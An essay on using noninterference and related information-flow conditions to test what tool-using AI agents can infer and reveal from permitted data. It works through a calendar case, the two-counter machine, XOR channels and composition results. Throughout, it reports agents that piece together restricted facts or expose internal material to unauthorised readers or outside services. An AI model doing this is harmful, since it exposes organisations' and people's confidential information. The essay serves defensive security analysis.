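# Noninterference as a Test of What AI Agents with Tools Can Infer from Permitted Outputs

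## The problem: a restricted fact and a set of permitted outputs

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated noninterference, a computer security condition that holds when changing a system's protected inputs changes nothing that a less trusted observer can see. It could have a new use in testing AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a search engine, one after another. An organisation that deploys an agent normally decides which tools and files it may use. The agent can stay within these permissions and still infer something that the organisation meant to hide from the agent or from whoever reads its answer. Whether noninterference or one of its successors can detect this depends a good deal on how agents work and who is observing.

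OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out* describes an agent that compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's and finds a pattern that points to an unannounced transaction. The agent has permission to read both calendars, and it has not been told about a deal or opened any confidential document. It then adds the line "the deal is moving" to an executive briefing, which goes to someone without clearance to know that there is a deal.

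The existence of the deal is a restricted fact, meaning a fact that a given observer should not learn, whether or not anyone has written it down. The calendar entries are permitted outputs, meaning the rules let the agent see each one individually. Inference by combination is learning a restricted fact from several permitted outputs, none of which reveals it alone. OODA Loop points out that a safeguard that inspects every action before it happens would not have blocked the reads, because the rules permit each one.

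The calendar case is an illustration, but CIO's *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026) reports a similar case from a security test. An IT-support agent could read a company's support tickets, policy documents and staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Starting from a routine access request, the agent pieced together within two hours a reorganisation in progress that nobody involved had clearance to discuss. No tool call broke policy and no permission was wrong. This is one practitioner's account and the article includes no log of the run, so it is evidence that such inference can happen but hardly any evidence of how often it does.

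The article calls this the mosaic effect, a term from intelligence and privacy work. Coalition for Secure AI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* lists a "semantic mosaic effect" as one of two problems in agent security that still lack a proven fix. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They similarly count limits on aggregation, meaning what an agent may put together from separately authorised tools, among the main remaining gaps.

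### How an agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened, and save the summary in a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, fetches the messages, writes the summary and saves the file.

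The model reads a text, called its context, and writes a continuation. The context starts with the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. To use a tool, the model writes a call that names the tool and gives its arguments. An ordinary program around the model does the searching or saving, then adds the call and its result to the context. The model reads the updated context and writes either another call or a final answer.

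Each call can therefore depend on everything before it. Suppose the agent in the calendar case prepares a weekly briefing. It opens the banker's calendar and finds four meetings in ten days under a code name, so it opens the legal team's calendar and finds the same code name at the same hours. If the banker had spent those two weeks at a conference, the agent would have had no reason to open the legal team's calendar. The sequence of calls thus carries some information about what the agent has found, even before it writes any message.

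What the model writes also goes into the context. An agent often makes notes between calls, and a note such as "these two are probably working on an acquisition" stays beside the calendar entries, where the model reads it at every later step. Some agents also save notes to a memory store and load them in a later session, and when several agents share a task, one agent's answer becomes another's input. A guess can therefore remain in use after the evidence for it has left the context. The line in the briefing may rest on a note from last week, in which case the log of this week's run will not show the calendar. The writer in CIO met a related difficulty in a pilot study of agents that modify themselves. After a shallow reset of an agent's description of itself, each action passed the audit individually, but the agent's behaviour had not reverted with the description. The writer worries that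 an agent reset by its operators after an incident may keep acting on what remains in its memory.

A patient human analyst with the same access could also have spotted the deal. According to the argument in CIO, organisations relied, without planning to, on analysts being slow and becoming uneasy before the twelfth sensitive query in a row. Agents remove that delay. They also have a growing number of tools to combine. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

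### Access, flow and inference

People discussing what an agent may know tend to conflate three questions: whether a party may open a file, where the data goes afterwards, and what somebody can work out from it.

Access control determines whether the agent may open the file. Christodorescu and colleagues call it a "gate" because it only produces a yes or a no. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there. Even if the organisation has settled those permissions, access control in the calendar case correctly grants access twice and then has no further role.

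Information flow is about where the data goes next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software. The gate has to let the agent have the key, but the key must go only to the upload server. To enforce this, a system can label the key with who may see it or how far to trust it, and carry the label along as programs copy and transform the data. Tracking labels through a system and blocking forbidden flows is called information-flow control.

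OODA Loop's *Your next insider threat doesn't have a badge* describes a case that suits this method well. An agent reads a customer record, summarises it, and sends the summary to an outside address. Each step passes its own check. If the record had a label restricting it to staff, and the summary inherited that label, the label would stop the email.

Some incidents that people describe as agents leaking secrets are failures of flow, in which existing protected material ends up in the wrong place and nobody has to deduce anything. In Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, the operator of a public site for AI-written analysis recounts how an agent published a security firm's internal material on the site, correctly attributed. The agent apparently also had access to the firm's internal intelligence platform. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* covers a larger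 incident at Meta, where an internal agent exposed proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets for about two hours to engineers without authorisation to view them.

The line about the deal is different because it is not a copy of anything in either calendar. Whether labels would have stopped it depends on who could open the calendars. If the recipient of the briefing could not, both calendars carry a label that excludes the recipient. A careful system passes that label on to whatever the agent writes after reading them, so the line never arrives. But in many offices anyone can look at anyone's calendar. Both labels then allow the recipient, the conclusion inherits a label that does too, and the system lets it through. Each label is accurate for its own entry, but nobody has labelled the combination, which would be hard to do in advance because somebody would first have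 to think of it.

Surapani and colleagues keep a graph of authority, which records who delegated what to whom, separate from a graph of information, which records where content came from and where it can go. They assign the aggregation problem to the graph of information. Such a graph could show that a line in a briefing descends from two calendars, but it would not by itself show what a reader can conclude from the line. Their example of the problem is a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts and infers a relationship between people that no single tool disclosed. They also recognize that nobody can simply forbid such inference, because people want agents for synthesis, and an agent that is better at synthesis derives more facts that are in none of its sources.

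Security researchers call protected inputs high and unprotected inputs low, and a high input must stay hidden from a low observer. These levels depend on the person, so the deal is high with respect to the recipient of the briefing but not to the banker working on it. Under an open-calendar policy, the calendar entries are low with respect to the recipient, even though they depend on the deal, because the people working on it booked those meetings for it. A test for leaks can therefore give opposite results depending on whether it starts from the deal or from the calendars. If the calendars count as harmless inputs, a briefing that draws only on them looks harmless as well.

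### Where the observer stands

A leak is defined relative to an observer, whose view is everything they see during a run, in order. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (2025) illustrates this with a staged conversation. One agent holds a person's profile and an instruction to protect that person's privacy. Another, posing as an insurance agent, questions it over several turns, and an auditor tries to predict the secret from all the exchanges so far. In the example, the questioner asks how the man's family medical history might have influenced his preventive care, and the other agent mentions his mother's cystic fibrosis as a reason for doctors to monitor his lungs. An auditor who read each reply in isolation would miss anything that can be inferred only from several replies together.

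With the calendar case there are at least three places where an observer might stand, and each calls for its own test.

The agent itself is one possible observer, and its view is its context. The test is then whether the tool results together let the agent work out that there is a deal. They do, so the agent fails before it starts writing the briefing. This may matter even if the agent tells no one, since at least one court has treated an agent's access as significant in itself. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a December 2 ruling in a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was representing himself. Tillman had given an AI coding tool access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards required by the court's protective order. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, since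 the files never left his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that the access still counted as submission. The ruling interprets the wording of one order and concerns files that the agent could open, so it doesn't address conclusions that an agent might draw from permitted files.

The law already addresses the conclusions people draw from confidential information. Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other* recalls that American courts sometimes bar lawyers who have seen a rival's confidential papers from drafting patents, because it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize" what it has learned. The comparison with agents holds only partly, because an operator can delete an agent's context and start again, which nobody can do with a lawyer. Within a single run, though, a model that has read everything in the context writes every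 sentence, and an instruction to disregard some of it is just more text for the model to read.

If the observer is the recipient of the agent's output, the view includes only the briefing. The agent can pass even if it has worked out the deal, provided that the briefing would read the same if there were no deal. This is stricter than a ban on mentioning the deal, because the recipient's view also includes gaps, such as four meetings missing this week from a briefing that normally lists the banker's meetings. The result also depends on the recipient, since the same line would reveal nothing new to the head of the deal team. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, builds on this dependence by varying the direction in which information travels inside a company, for instance upward or sideways. It also divides the material that the agent retrieves into an essential set, which the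 task needs, and a sensitive set, which should stay out of the message. The agent reads both sets, so a test with the agent as observer could not measure how well it handled them.

An observer can also be an outside service that the agent consults, which sees only the agent's queries. Gurung and Pardinas (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied research agents that use both private documents and web search, and found that the agents' queries frequently revealed private information. Suppose that the agent with the two calendars notices the code name, looks up the rules for notifying regulators of a merger, searches for the name of a competitor, and then writes a briefing that reveals none of this. The recipient learns nothing about the deal from the briefing, but the company that runs the search engine can make a fair guess from the queries that a deal is under way.

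## Goguen and Meseguer's condition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered systems shared by several people, some of whom must not find out what the others are doing. Earlier researchers had mostly defined security for such systems through access control. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that it is easy to build a system that obeys the letter of its access rules and is obviously insecure, and that the rules give designers no guidance once the mechanism they describe proves inadequate. Goguen and Meseguer instead defined the goal, which is that nothing the high users do may affect what the low users see, and left the choice of mechanism to the designer.

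### The machine and its histories

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as an ordinary state machine with sets of users, commands, outputs and states. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment, such as files, programs and messages. One state is the initial state. The transition function, do(s, u, c), gives the state that follows when user u issues command c in state s. The output function, out(s, u), gives what user u sees in state s, such as the contents of a screen. Permissions are part of the transition function. If a user may not issue a command, the command leaves the state unchanged, so do(s, u, c) = s.

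A history is a list of user-command pairs in the order the users issued the commands. Applying the transition function to each pair in turn, starting from the initial state, gives exactly one final state. A history w therefore determines what each user u sees at the end, which we write as out(w, u).

To purge a history, delete every pair whose user is high and keep the rest in order. If Ann is high and Bob is low, purging

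(Ann, write), (Bob, add), (Ann, delete), (Bob, read)

leaves (Bob, add), (Bob, read). The system satisfies noninterference if, for every history w and every low user u,

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u).

Under this condition, a low user always sees what they would have seen if no high user had ever used the machine. "Every history" includes those that nobody is likely to type, because an attacker would look there.

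Goguen and Meseguer also allow the purge to delete particular commands instead of particular users. In their example, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with some user, and the file did not exist at the start. This user will then always get the response that there is no such file, whatever anyone has done to it. The condition hides the file's existence as well as its contents, which is the kind of protection the calendar case requires for the unannounced deal.

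Purging can leave a history that makes little sense, such as one in which somebody opens a file that nobody created. The transition function must therefore have a result for every command in every state, even if that result is an error. Mardziel (2007) illustrates the consequences with a model in which one bird sings a note and a second bird repeats it. If the purge deletes the original note, the second bird is repeating a note that nobody sang, so the machine enters an error state. This changes the second bird's output, which counts as interference.

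### Two counters

An example machine has two counters, h and l, both starting at 0. The command "add" raises h by 1 when the high user issues it and l by 1 when the low user issues it. The low user can also issue "read", which changes neither counter.

Suppose first that "read" displays l. After any history, l equals the number of times the low user has added. Purging deletes none of those additions, so "read" displays the same value after the full history and the purged one, and the condition holds.

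Now suppose that "read" displays h + l. If the high user adds, the low user adds, and the low user then reads, the display is 2. The purged history contains only the low user's addition and reading, and the display is 1. One such history is enough for the condition to fail. Rushby describes a command and its output as an experiment that a user performs to learn about the history. Here, a low user who has added once and reads 2 knows that the high user has also added once. The low user doesn't need permission to open h to learn this, because the displayed sum includes h.

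The condition concerns only the output, so a program can use a high input and still satisfy it. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* give the example of a function that returns y + y if x is greater than 0 and 2y otherwise. The function examines x but returns the same value either way, so x does not interfere with the output. A system that tracks labels through the function would normally mark the result as depending on x.

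### Checking single steps

Even the two-counter machine has infinitely many histories, so nobody can verify the condition by trying them all. Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, solved this with a theorem that replaces the claim about all histories with checks on single steps. Rushby gives a convenient version of these unwinding conditions. The verifier first decides when two states count as "looking the same" to the low user, and then checks three things:

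- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same, the low user gets the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same, they still look the same after the same command in both.
- **Local respect:** a high command leads to a state that looks the same as the state before it.

We can show that this is enough by comparing two copies of the machine, one running the full history and the other the purged history. Both start in the same state. When a low command comes, both carry it out, and by step consistency they still look the same to the low user. When a high command comes, only the copy with the full history carries it out, and by local respect this makes no visible difference to the low user. The final states therefore look the same to the low user, and by output consistency the low user sees the same output.

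The machine that displays l passes all three checks if two states count as looking the same whenever they have the same l. Both states then produce the same display. Any given command either adds 1 to l in both states or leaves l unchanged in both, and the high user's "add" never changes l.

No definition of "looking the same" satisfies both local respect and output consistency for the machine that displays the sum. Local respect requires the initial state to look the same as the state after one high addition. Output consistency then requires the same display in both states, but the machine displays 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

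If the checks fail for one definition of "looking the same", the system may still be secure, because the verifier may have picked a bad definition. Rushby proves that every secure system has a definition that passes. Under that definition, two reachable states look the same if, after any sequence of commands is run from both, any command from the low user would produce the same output in each.

### Comparing two runs

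Purging compares what happened with what would have happened if the high users had done nothing. Someone testing a system often wants to compare two different secrets, such as a merger with one company and a merger with another. For a deterministic machine, this amounts to the same condition. Suppose that two histories, w and w′, contain the same low commands in the same order. They have the same purged history, so if noninterference holds,

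out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u) = out(purge(w′), u) = out(w′, u).

Conversely, choosing the purged history as w′ gives back the original condition. Von Oheimb points out in *Information Flow Control Revisited* that the purge version, taken literally, only prevents an observer from deducing that all the secret actions in a history took place. The two-run version covers any insertion or deletion of secret actions. For deterministic systems, the chain of equalities above shows that the purge version implies the two-run version. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) proves the two versions equivalent in a more general setting, where a history can have several possible outputs.

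Both versions are in current use. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) works with purged histories, while *Wanilla* (2025), an analysis for programs in the web format WebAssembly, requires any two inputs with the same low parts to produce outputs with the same low parts. Showing a violation of either version takes at least two runs, because the condition is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs. A monitor watching a single run therefore cannot detect a violation.

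### From identical views to no inference

The equation above is about what the low user sees at the end of a history. But each earlier output is also the final output of a shorter history, so the condition covers everything the low user sees. The low users' whole view therefore depends only on their own inputs.

An observer draws conclusions from their view and what they already knew. If their view is the same with or without a deal, they will reach the same conclusion in both cases, though they may happen to guess correctly. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, make this precise with a standard definition of knowledge: someone knows a fact if it is true in every situation in which they would have the same view. An observer who would have the same view with or without a deal therefore does not know whether there is one.

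The argument holds however capable the observer is, because a better reasoner or a newer language model still starts from the same view. This is an advantage over audits in which another model tries to predict the secret from a conversation, since a failed prediction may only mean that the auditor was not good enough.

The argument also works with probabilities. Let H be the high inputs, L the low inputs and V the low observer's view. In a deterministic system that satisfies the condition, V depends only on L, so someone who knows L learns nothing more about H from V:

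P(H | L, V) = P(H | L).

If H and L are also independent, P(H | L) = P(H), and the observer's probabilities for H don't change. Claude Shannon used this standard to define secrecy for ciphers in 1949, as Halpern and O'Neill recall.

The conclusion rests on several premises, and agents put pressure on all of them.

Goguen and Meseguer's condition assumes that the system is deterministic. If the same history can produce different outputs, two runs may differ by chance rather than because of the secret. Language models normally choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so agents do not satisfy this assumption. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which introduces a small programming language for agents, therefore states its guarantee in terms of the probabilities of outputs.

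Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains all the information that the system gives to users. They note that users can presumably also learn things outside the system, but they do not try to describe this. The result can depend on what the modeller lists as an output. *Security Science* gives the example of an elevator that only Alice and Bob use. If Alice comes home and leaves it on floor 1, Bob can learn that she is home by calling it to floor 1 and finding it already there. A modeller who recorded only that Bob gets an elevator would conclude that Alice does not interfere with him. With an agent, a modeller might record the text of the answer but forget to record how long the agent took to produce it.

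**The condition assumes that secrets enter through high inputs.** Purging deletes commands, so it cannot remove anything that was in the machine from the start. Suppose that the initial state contains a secret number and that "read" displays it to the low user. The low user sees the same number after the full history and after the purged one, so the system satisfies noninterference even though it reveals the secret. The Purdue slides list the absence of sensitive information in the initial state among the implicit assumptions of the 1982 model. This assumption matters for agents because they often start with files in their workspace and notes in their memory store. Von Oheimb describes two remedies. One treats the creation of the initial secrets as high commands at the beginning of the history. The other is his condition of nonleakage, which requires the same commands to produce the same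 low outputs from any two initial states that differ only in their secrets.

Von Oheimb applied nonleakage to a smart card processor, the Infineon SLE66. An earlier security model of the chip counted a secret as revealed only if its representation appeared on the external interface, so it missed partial and indirect leaks. Searching an agent's answer for the exact words of a confidential document relies on a similar assumption. Using nonleakage, von Oheimb found that the chip unavoidably reveals whether certain secret functions are available. There was also a possible leak of a single secret value, which the designers had explicitly allowed because they had no practical way to prevent it. Von Oheimb considers this leak harmless because the chip locks itself immediately afterwards and nobody can obtain both an encrypted value and the key.

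Using noninterference to test what an observer can infer assumes that the secret is independent of the low inputs. Suppose there is a secret deal in 5 percent of weeks, and that four meetings under one code name appear in 60 percent of the weeks with a deal but in only 2 percent of the others. Someone who sees four such meetings should raise their probability of a deal from 5 percent to about 61 percent. Yet a program that only displays the calendar satisfies noninterference if the entries count as low inputs, because the condition guarantees only that the program adds nothing to what those inputs already reveal.

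This last premise also explains an exclusion that seems to be a problem for using noninterference against inference by combination. The 1982 paper explicitly excludes the inference of unauthorized information from authorized information, which Goguen and Meseguer call the aggregation problem. The abstract of their 1984 paper adds that unwinding and the control of such inferences "are not closely related to each other". The exclusion makes sense if the authorized information is a low input, because the condition does not restrict what people can learn from low inputs. If the restricted fact is the high input, however, every output that depends on it must pass the test, including outputs that somebody has already authorized. Noninterference can therefore detect inference by combination, but only if the tester also tests the permitted outputs.

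### Fitting an agent into the model

Suppose the observer is whoever receives the agent's final message. The machine is the agent together with its tools and data, and its state includes the agent's context. Instructions and incoming data are the commands, and whoever supplies them is a user. Goguen and Meseguer note that a "user" in their model can be a process, so the supplier need not be a person. The transition function adds the new text, runs the model and carries out any tool call. The output is the message, and the high inputs are whatever data depends on the restricted fact.

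Local respect requires a high input to leave the state looking the same to the recipient. This is difficult for an agent because once a tool result about the deal is in the context, the model uses it along with the rest of the context to write everything that follows. Two contexts that differ in this result look the same to the recipient only if the model would write the same briefing from both, whatever happens before it is written, and nobody can establish that by reading the contexts. Local respect is much easier to achieve if the designer keeps the result out of any context that the model uses for the briefing.

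Choosing a different observer changes the role of almost everything, as the calendar case shows:

| Observer | The machine | Low commands | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The tools and the data behind them | Tool calls | Tool results |
| The recipient of the briefing | The agent, its tools and its data | The recipient's requests, if any | The briefing |
| An outside search engine | The agent, its other tools and its data | The search results it returns | The agent's queries |

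A tool call is a command if the observer is the agent, an internal step if the observer is the recipient, and an output if the observer is a search engine receiving the call. A system can therefore satisfy the condition for one observer and violate it for another.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft, and sends the result to someone outside the organisation. The assistant can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service. Whether this system passes the test depends on the observer. Suppose the customers' names are the high inputs and the final report contains only the number of complaints about each product. The system passes with the external recipient as observer, because the report is the same whatever the names are. It fails with the hosted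 service as observer if the assistant sent the service the full records. With the reviewer as observer, the result depends on whether the draft contained any names. Zhou and Zhang stress that a valid permission at one of these boundaries does not establish permission at the next. Similarly, passing the test at one boundary does not establish that the system passes at the next.

Designers who use information-flow control for agents have generally chosen the recipient. Like several earlier systems, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted. One of its rules allows a tool call to send data out only if every recipient may read that data. The planning model may learn anything under these assumptions, so this kind of guarantee does not help an organisation that wants to hide the deal from the agent itself.

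The tester must also decide what the machine includes. If it starts with calendars that anyone may open, the briefing passes the test even though it reveals the deal. To make the deal a high input, the tester has to include the people who book meetings because of it. The model allows this, since Goguen and Meseguer intended it to cover systems that are partly or entirely manual. They also held that a community's security needs have to be settled before anyone writes a formal requirement or models the system, and that only the final step, verification, is purely mathematical.

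Purging has to be adapted because an agent chooses its calls based on earlier results. If a tester deleted the deal team's bookings and replayed the agent's old calls, the agent would be trying to open meetings that no longer exist. When the recipient is the observer, the tester can avoid this by changing the bookings and running the agent again, since the calls are part of the machine and may change too. When the agent is the observer, its calls are the low commands, which the 1982 condition treats as a fixed list. Some later definitions replace the list with a strategy, a rule that picks the next call from what the agent has seen so far.

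## Random outputs and choices that depend on earlier outputs

Agents don't fit Goguen and Meseguer's condition because they sample their text randomly, and both they and their users choose many inputs after seeing earlier outputs. Researchers began proposing replacements in the mid-1980s, but several accept systems that plainly leak, and an agent can easily leak in the same ways.

### Ruling out secrets

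David Sutherland proposed nondeducibility in a 1986 paper, *A Model of Information*. As Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* explains, Sutherland treats every possible run of the system as a possible world. Someone who sees part of a run can discard the worlds that don't match it. Information flows from the high inputs to the low observer if some view lets the observer discard every world with a particular high input. Nondeducibility requires that this never happens. For every possible sequence of high inputs h and every possible low view v, there must be a run that contains both. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, puts this in terms of probabilities:

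if P(h) > 0 and P(v) > 0, then P(h | v) > 0.

For a deterministic system with one high user and one low user, nondeducibility is equivalent to noninterference. They are no longer equivalent when the system has randomness or a second high user. In an example from the Purdue lecture, one high user writes a message in bits and another supplies a stream of random bits. The low user receives the XOR of the two streams, which is 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If the random bits are fair coin flips, the low user learns nothing about the message. The system still violates noninterference, because changing a message bit while keeping the random bit changes the output, but it satisfies nondeducibility, because any output can come from any message.

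Nondeducibility also accepts the cipher if the "random" bits are 0 in 99 percent of cases, which lets the low user read most of the message directly. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong's *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* gives a program with the same weakness. It reads a secret number and reports to the low user whether the number is even or odd. Either report is possible for either kind of number, so the low user can never rule anything out, but the report is right 99 percent of the time. If the program reports on the same number twice, with independent errors, both reports are wrong in only one case in 10,000. In a version from Purdue University, a low user reads a high user's file one character at a time and gets each letter right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

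The obvious repair is to compare how probable each view is, instead of asking whether it is possible. Probabilistic noninterference requires that for any low inputs l, any two sequences of high inputs h and h′, and any low view v,

P(v | h, l) = P(v | h′, l).

The 99 percent channel fails because the report "even" has probability 0.99 for an even number and 0.01 for an odd one. The cipher passes only with fair bits. In a deterministic system every probability is 0 or 1, so the equation reduces to the comparison of two runs that defines ordinary noninterference.

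Bayes' theorem shows why this equation is the right one for inference. After seeing v, an observer's odds between two secrets h and h′ are the prior odds times P(v | h, l) / P(v | h′, l). Under probabilistic noninterference this ratio is always 1, so the odds do not change. Gray (1992) developed the probability theory needed to state such conditions for whole computer systems.

### Shared information and flow

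McLean makes a different objection, that nondeducibility describes shared information and not flow. The condition is symmetric. If some low view rules out a high value, that high value also rules out the low view, so the definition does not show which way the information went. The direction matters because security policies normally permit flow from low to high, as when a manager with clearance reads public documents.

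In McLean's example, a low user enters a number from some set, and the system shows it to a high user, who must then enter a different one. The low user can therefore rule out that number as the high user's. This counts as a leak under nondeducibility, even though the exclusion comes from the rule against repeating a number and not from anything the high user decided. Sutherland's definition of nondeducibility avoids this result only if the system must accept every input at every moment.

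McLean's alternative takes time into account. Let L(t) be the values that the low user can see at time t, and let H and L be the complete records of high and low values before t. His condition, which he calls the Flow Model, is

P(L(t) | H, L) = P(L(t) | L).

Under this condition, the high past must not help predict the low present beyond what the low past already does. McLean shows that even a condition of this kind needs care. Suppose a system copies every low message into a protected audit file before displaying it, so that a crash cannot erase the record. The audit file then predicts the next low message perfectly without influencing it. A version of the condition that uses only the previous step counts this as a leak. The version that uses complete records may not, but McLean leaves open whether it handles every such case, and concludes that a security breach requires a causal dependency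 as well as a statistical one.

An agent platform that logs each message before sending it has the structure of McLean's audit file. Probabilistic noninterference handles the log correctly as long as the tester treats h as an input to set, giving the system one high input and then another and comparing the results. Because the log is an output, the tester does not set it, and its correlation with the message does not count as a leak.

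McLean also points out that all these conditions protect only high inputs, but some systems produce sensitive results from unprotected inputs. A program that generates cryptographic keys may start from an ordinary number, and a marketing analysis may draw only on public data. Such a system could publish every key or analysis without violating noninterference, because it has no high input. McLean's solution is to treat the processing program as a high input. This suits results that are sensitive because of the work that went into them, such as an agent's ranking of takeover targets based on published accounts. It isn't needed for an agent that infers a deal from open calendars, because the tester can make the deal itself the high input.

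### A high user who reacts

Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson found a gap in 1990 that has nothing to do with biased probabilities. In their example, which O'Neill and colleagues turned into a short program, a machine repeats four steps:

1. It picks a random bit x.
2. It shows x to the high user.
3. It takes a bit y from the high user.
4. It sends x XOR y to the low user.

The low user never sees x. The possible rounds are:

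| x, shown to the high user | y, entered by the high user | Low user receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A low user who receives 0 cannot tell whether y was 0 or 1, and the same goes for a low user who receives 1. The machine therefore satisfies nondeducibility. But a high user who wants to send a secret bit s can wait for x and then enter y = x XOR s. The low user receives

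x XOR y = x XOR (x XOR s) = s.

The high user can send one bit per round this way without error. The low user still learns nothing about y, which is a random bit like x. The secret s was never an input to the machine, so a condition that protects inputs does not protect s.

Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, compare this with a machine that takes y before it shows x. The table of possible rounds is the same, but the high user must now commit to y without knowing x, so cannot control what the low user receives. A condition based only on which inputs go with which low outputs cannot distinguish this safe machine from the unsafe one. They note that Claude Shannon studied the same effect in 1958, showing that a sender with extra information about a channel can sometimes send more through it.

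Clark and Hunt use an example by David Sands to show that this matters even when nobody on the high side means to leak anything. A website asks Alice for her credit card number and promises never to send it to Bob. It then gives her a "special offer" code to enter later for a discount. The code is her card number, encrypted with a random key. When Alice enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the result to Bob. The site can support its promise with a valid proof that whatever Bob receives is compatible with every sequence of inputs Alice could have made, but Alice still leaks her number by entering the code as instructed.

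Agents are at least as likely as Alice to do this. They constantly copy identifiers and reference codes from one tool's result into the next tool's arguments, because many tools require it. If a customer-records tool returns a code and an outside service requires that code, the agent will probably supply it without checking what it contains.

Wittbold and Johnson responded by protecting the high user's strategy, the rule that picks each input from what the user has seen so far, instead of the inputs themselves. Their condition, nondeducibility on strategies, holds the low user's strategy fixed and requires that

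every low view that is possible under one high strategy is possible under every other high strategy.

The XOR machine fails because the low user always receives 0 if the high strategy is to enter y = x, and always receives 1 if it is to enter the opposite of x. The version that takes y first passes, because x is new in every round and no strategy can use it to choose y.

A test needs to account for both the high user's strategies and the probabilities of outputs. The 99 percent channel satisfies nondeducibility on strategies because both reports remain possible whatever the high user does. The XOR machine satisfies probabilistic noninterference if the tester fixes the high inputs in advance, because when x is a fair coin flip, the low user receives 0 or 1 with equal probability for either fixed value of y. Gray and Syverson combined the two ideas in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security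 of Probabilistic Systems*, and O'Neill and colleagues based their own probabilistic condition on this work.

### Connecting systems that are secure separately

Daryl McCullough studied randomness with system builders in mind, who want to assemble a secure system from already-checked parts. His generalized noninterference, from 1987, is stricter about timing than Sutherland's nondeducibility, which only requires that the high inputs fit somewhere into a run with the given low view. McCullough's condition requires every event to keep its place. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, states a slightly simplified version. For any two possible runs a and b, there must be a possible run with the high inputs of a and the low inputs and outputs of b. The high outputs may be anything.

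The weakness is that the high outputs are unconstrained. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) give an example with two small systems in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report to which McCullough contributed. They use it to argue against nondeducibility, but it also shows this problem clearly.

System A receives and sends high messages for a while. It then announces "stop" and tells the low user whether the total number of high messages it has received and sent is odd or even. The low user learns nothing about the messages A received, because A can send an extra high message at any time, which changes whether the total is odd or even. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of announcing it.

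When A and B are connected, each one's high outputs become high inputs to the other, and B receives A's "stop". Every message between them adds one to both counts. If A reports "odd" and B reports "even", the low user therefore knows that the pair received at least one high message from outside. An extra message between A and B can no longer hide this, because it changes both counts.

McCullough's example against generalized noninterference involves two systems that process high requests and pass them to each other. When the low user cancels the processing, each system may report "nothing to cancel" if it has no request waiting. A request that enters the connected pair circulates between the systems indefinitely, so one of them always has it and they can never both make the report. McLean works out a case in which each system is fast enough to leak nothing when it runs alone, and makes the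 report half of the time. The low user sees both reports in 25 percent of cases when there is no high request, and never when there is one. Connecting the systems therefore creates a channel that can carry roughly a sixth of a bit per use.

McLean identifies feedback as the cause. If system A only sends its outputs forward to system B, generalized noninterference still holds, because B can accept whatever A sends to cover A's high inputs. With feedback, A must also be able to accept B's reply to the changed message, then B must accept A's reply to that, and so on. Often no run satisfies all these conditions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that every connection without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it too.

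McCullough's solution was a stronger condition called restrictiveness, and his *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) presents it as a property that connected systems inherit from their parts. Like the unwinding conditions for deterministic machines, restrictiveness depends on a choice of which states "look the same" to the low user. Brackin and colleagues give three requirements:

- The machine can accept any input in any state.
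- If two states look the same and receive inputs with the same low part, they can move to states that look the same.
- If two states look the same and one can produce certain outputs, the other can produce outputs with the same low part, and the resulting states look the same.

System B violates the second requirement. Suppose its count is even and a high message arrives immediately before "stop". The states with and without this message have to look the same both before and after "stop". But B will then report "odd" with the message and "even" without it, and it is too late to send another message. Generalized noninterference does not detect this violation because it allows B to have sent another message earlier.

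For deterministic machines of the kind Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so the trouble with feedback comes from systems with several possible outputs. Restrictiveness still ignores how probable those outputs are. McLean describes a system that responds to a low command by printing either an earlier high input or a random string. The system satisfies generalized noninterference because the random string might match any input. He says his criticisms also apply to restrictiveness. *Probabilistic Interference in Restrictive Systems* examines P-restrictiveness, a version of restrictiveness that includes probabilities, and how it behaves when systems are combined.

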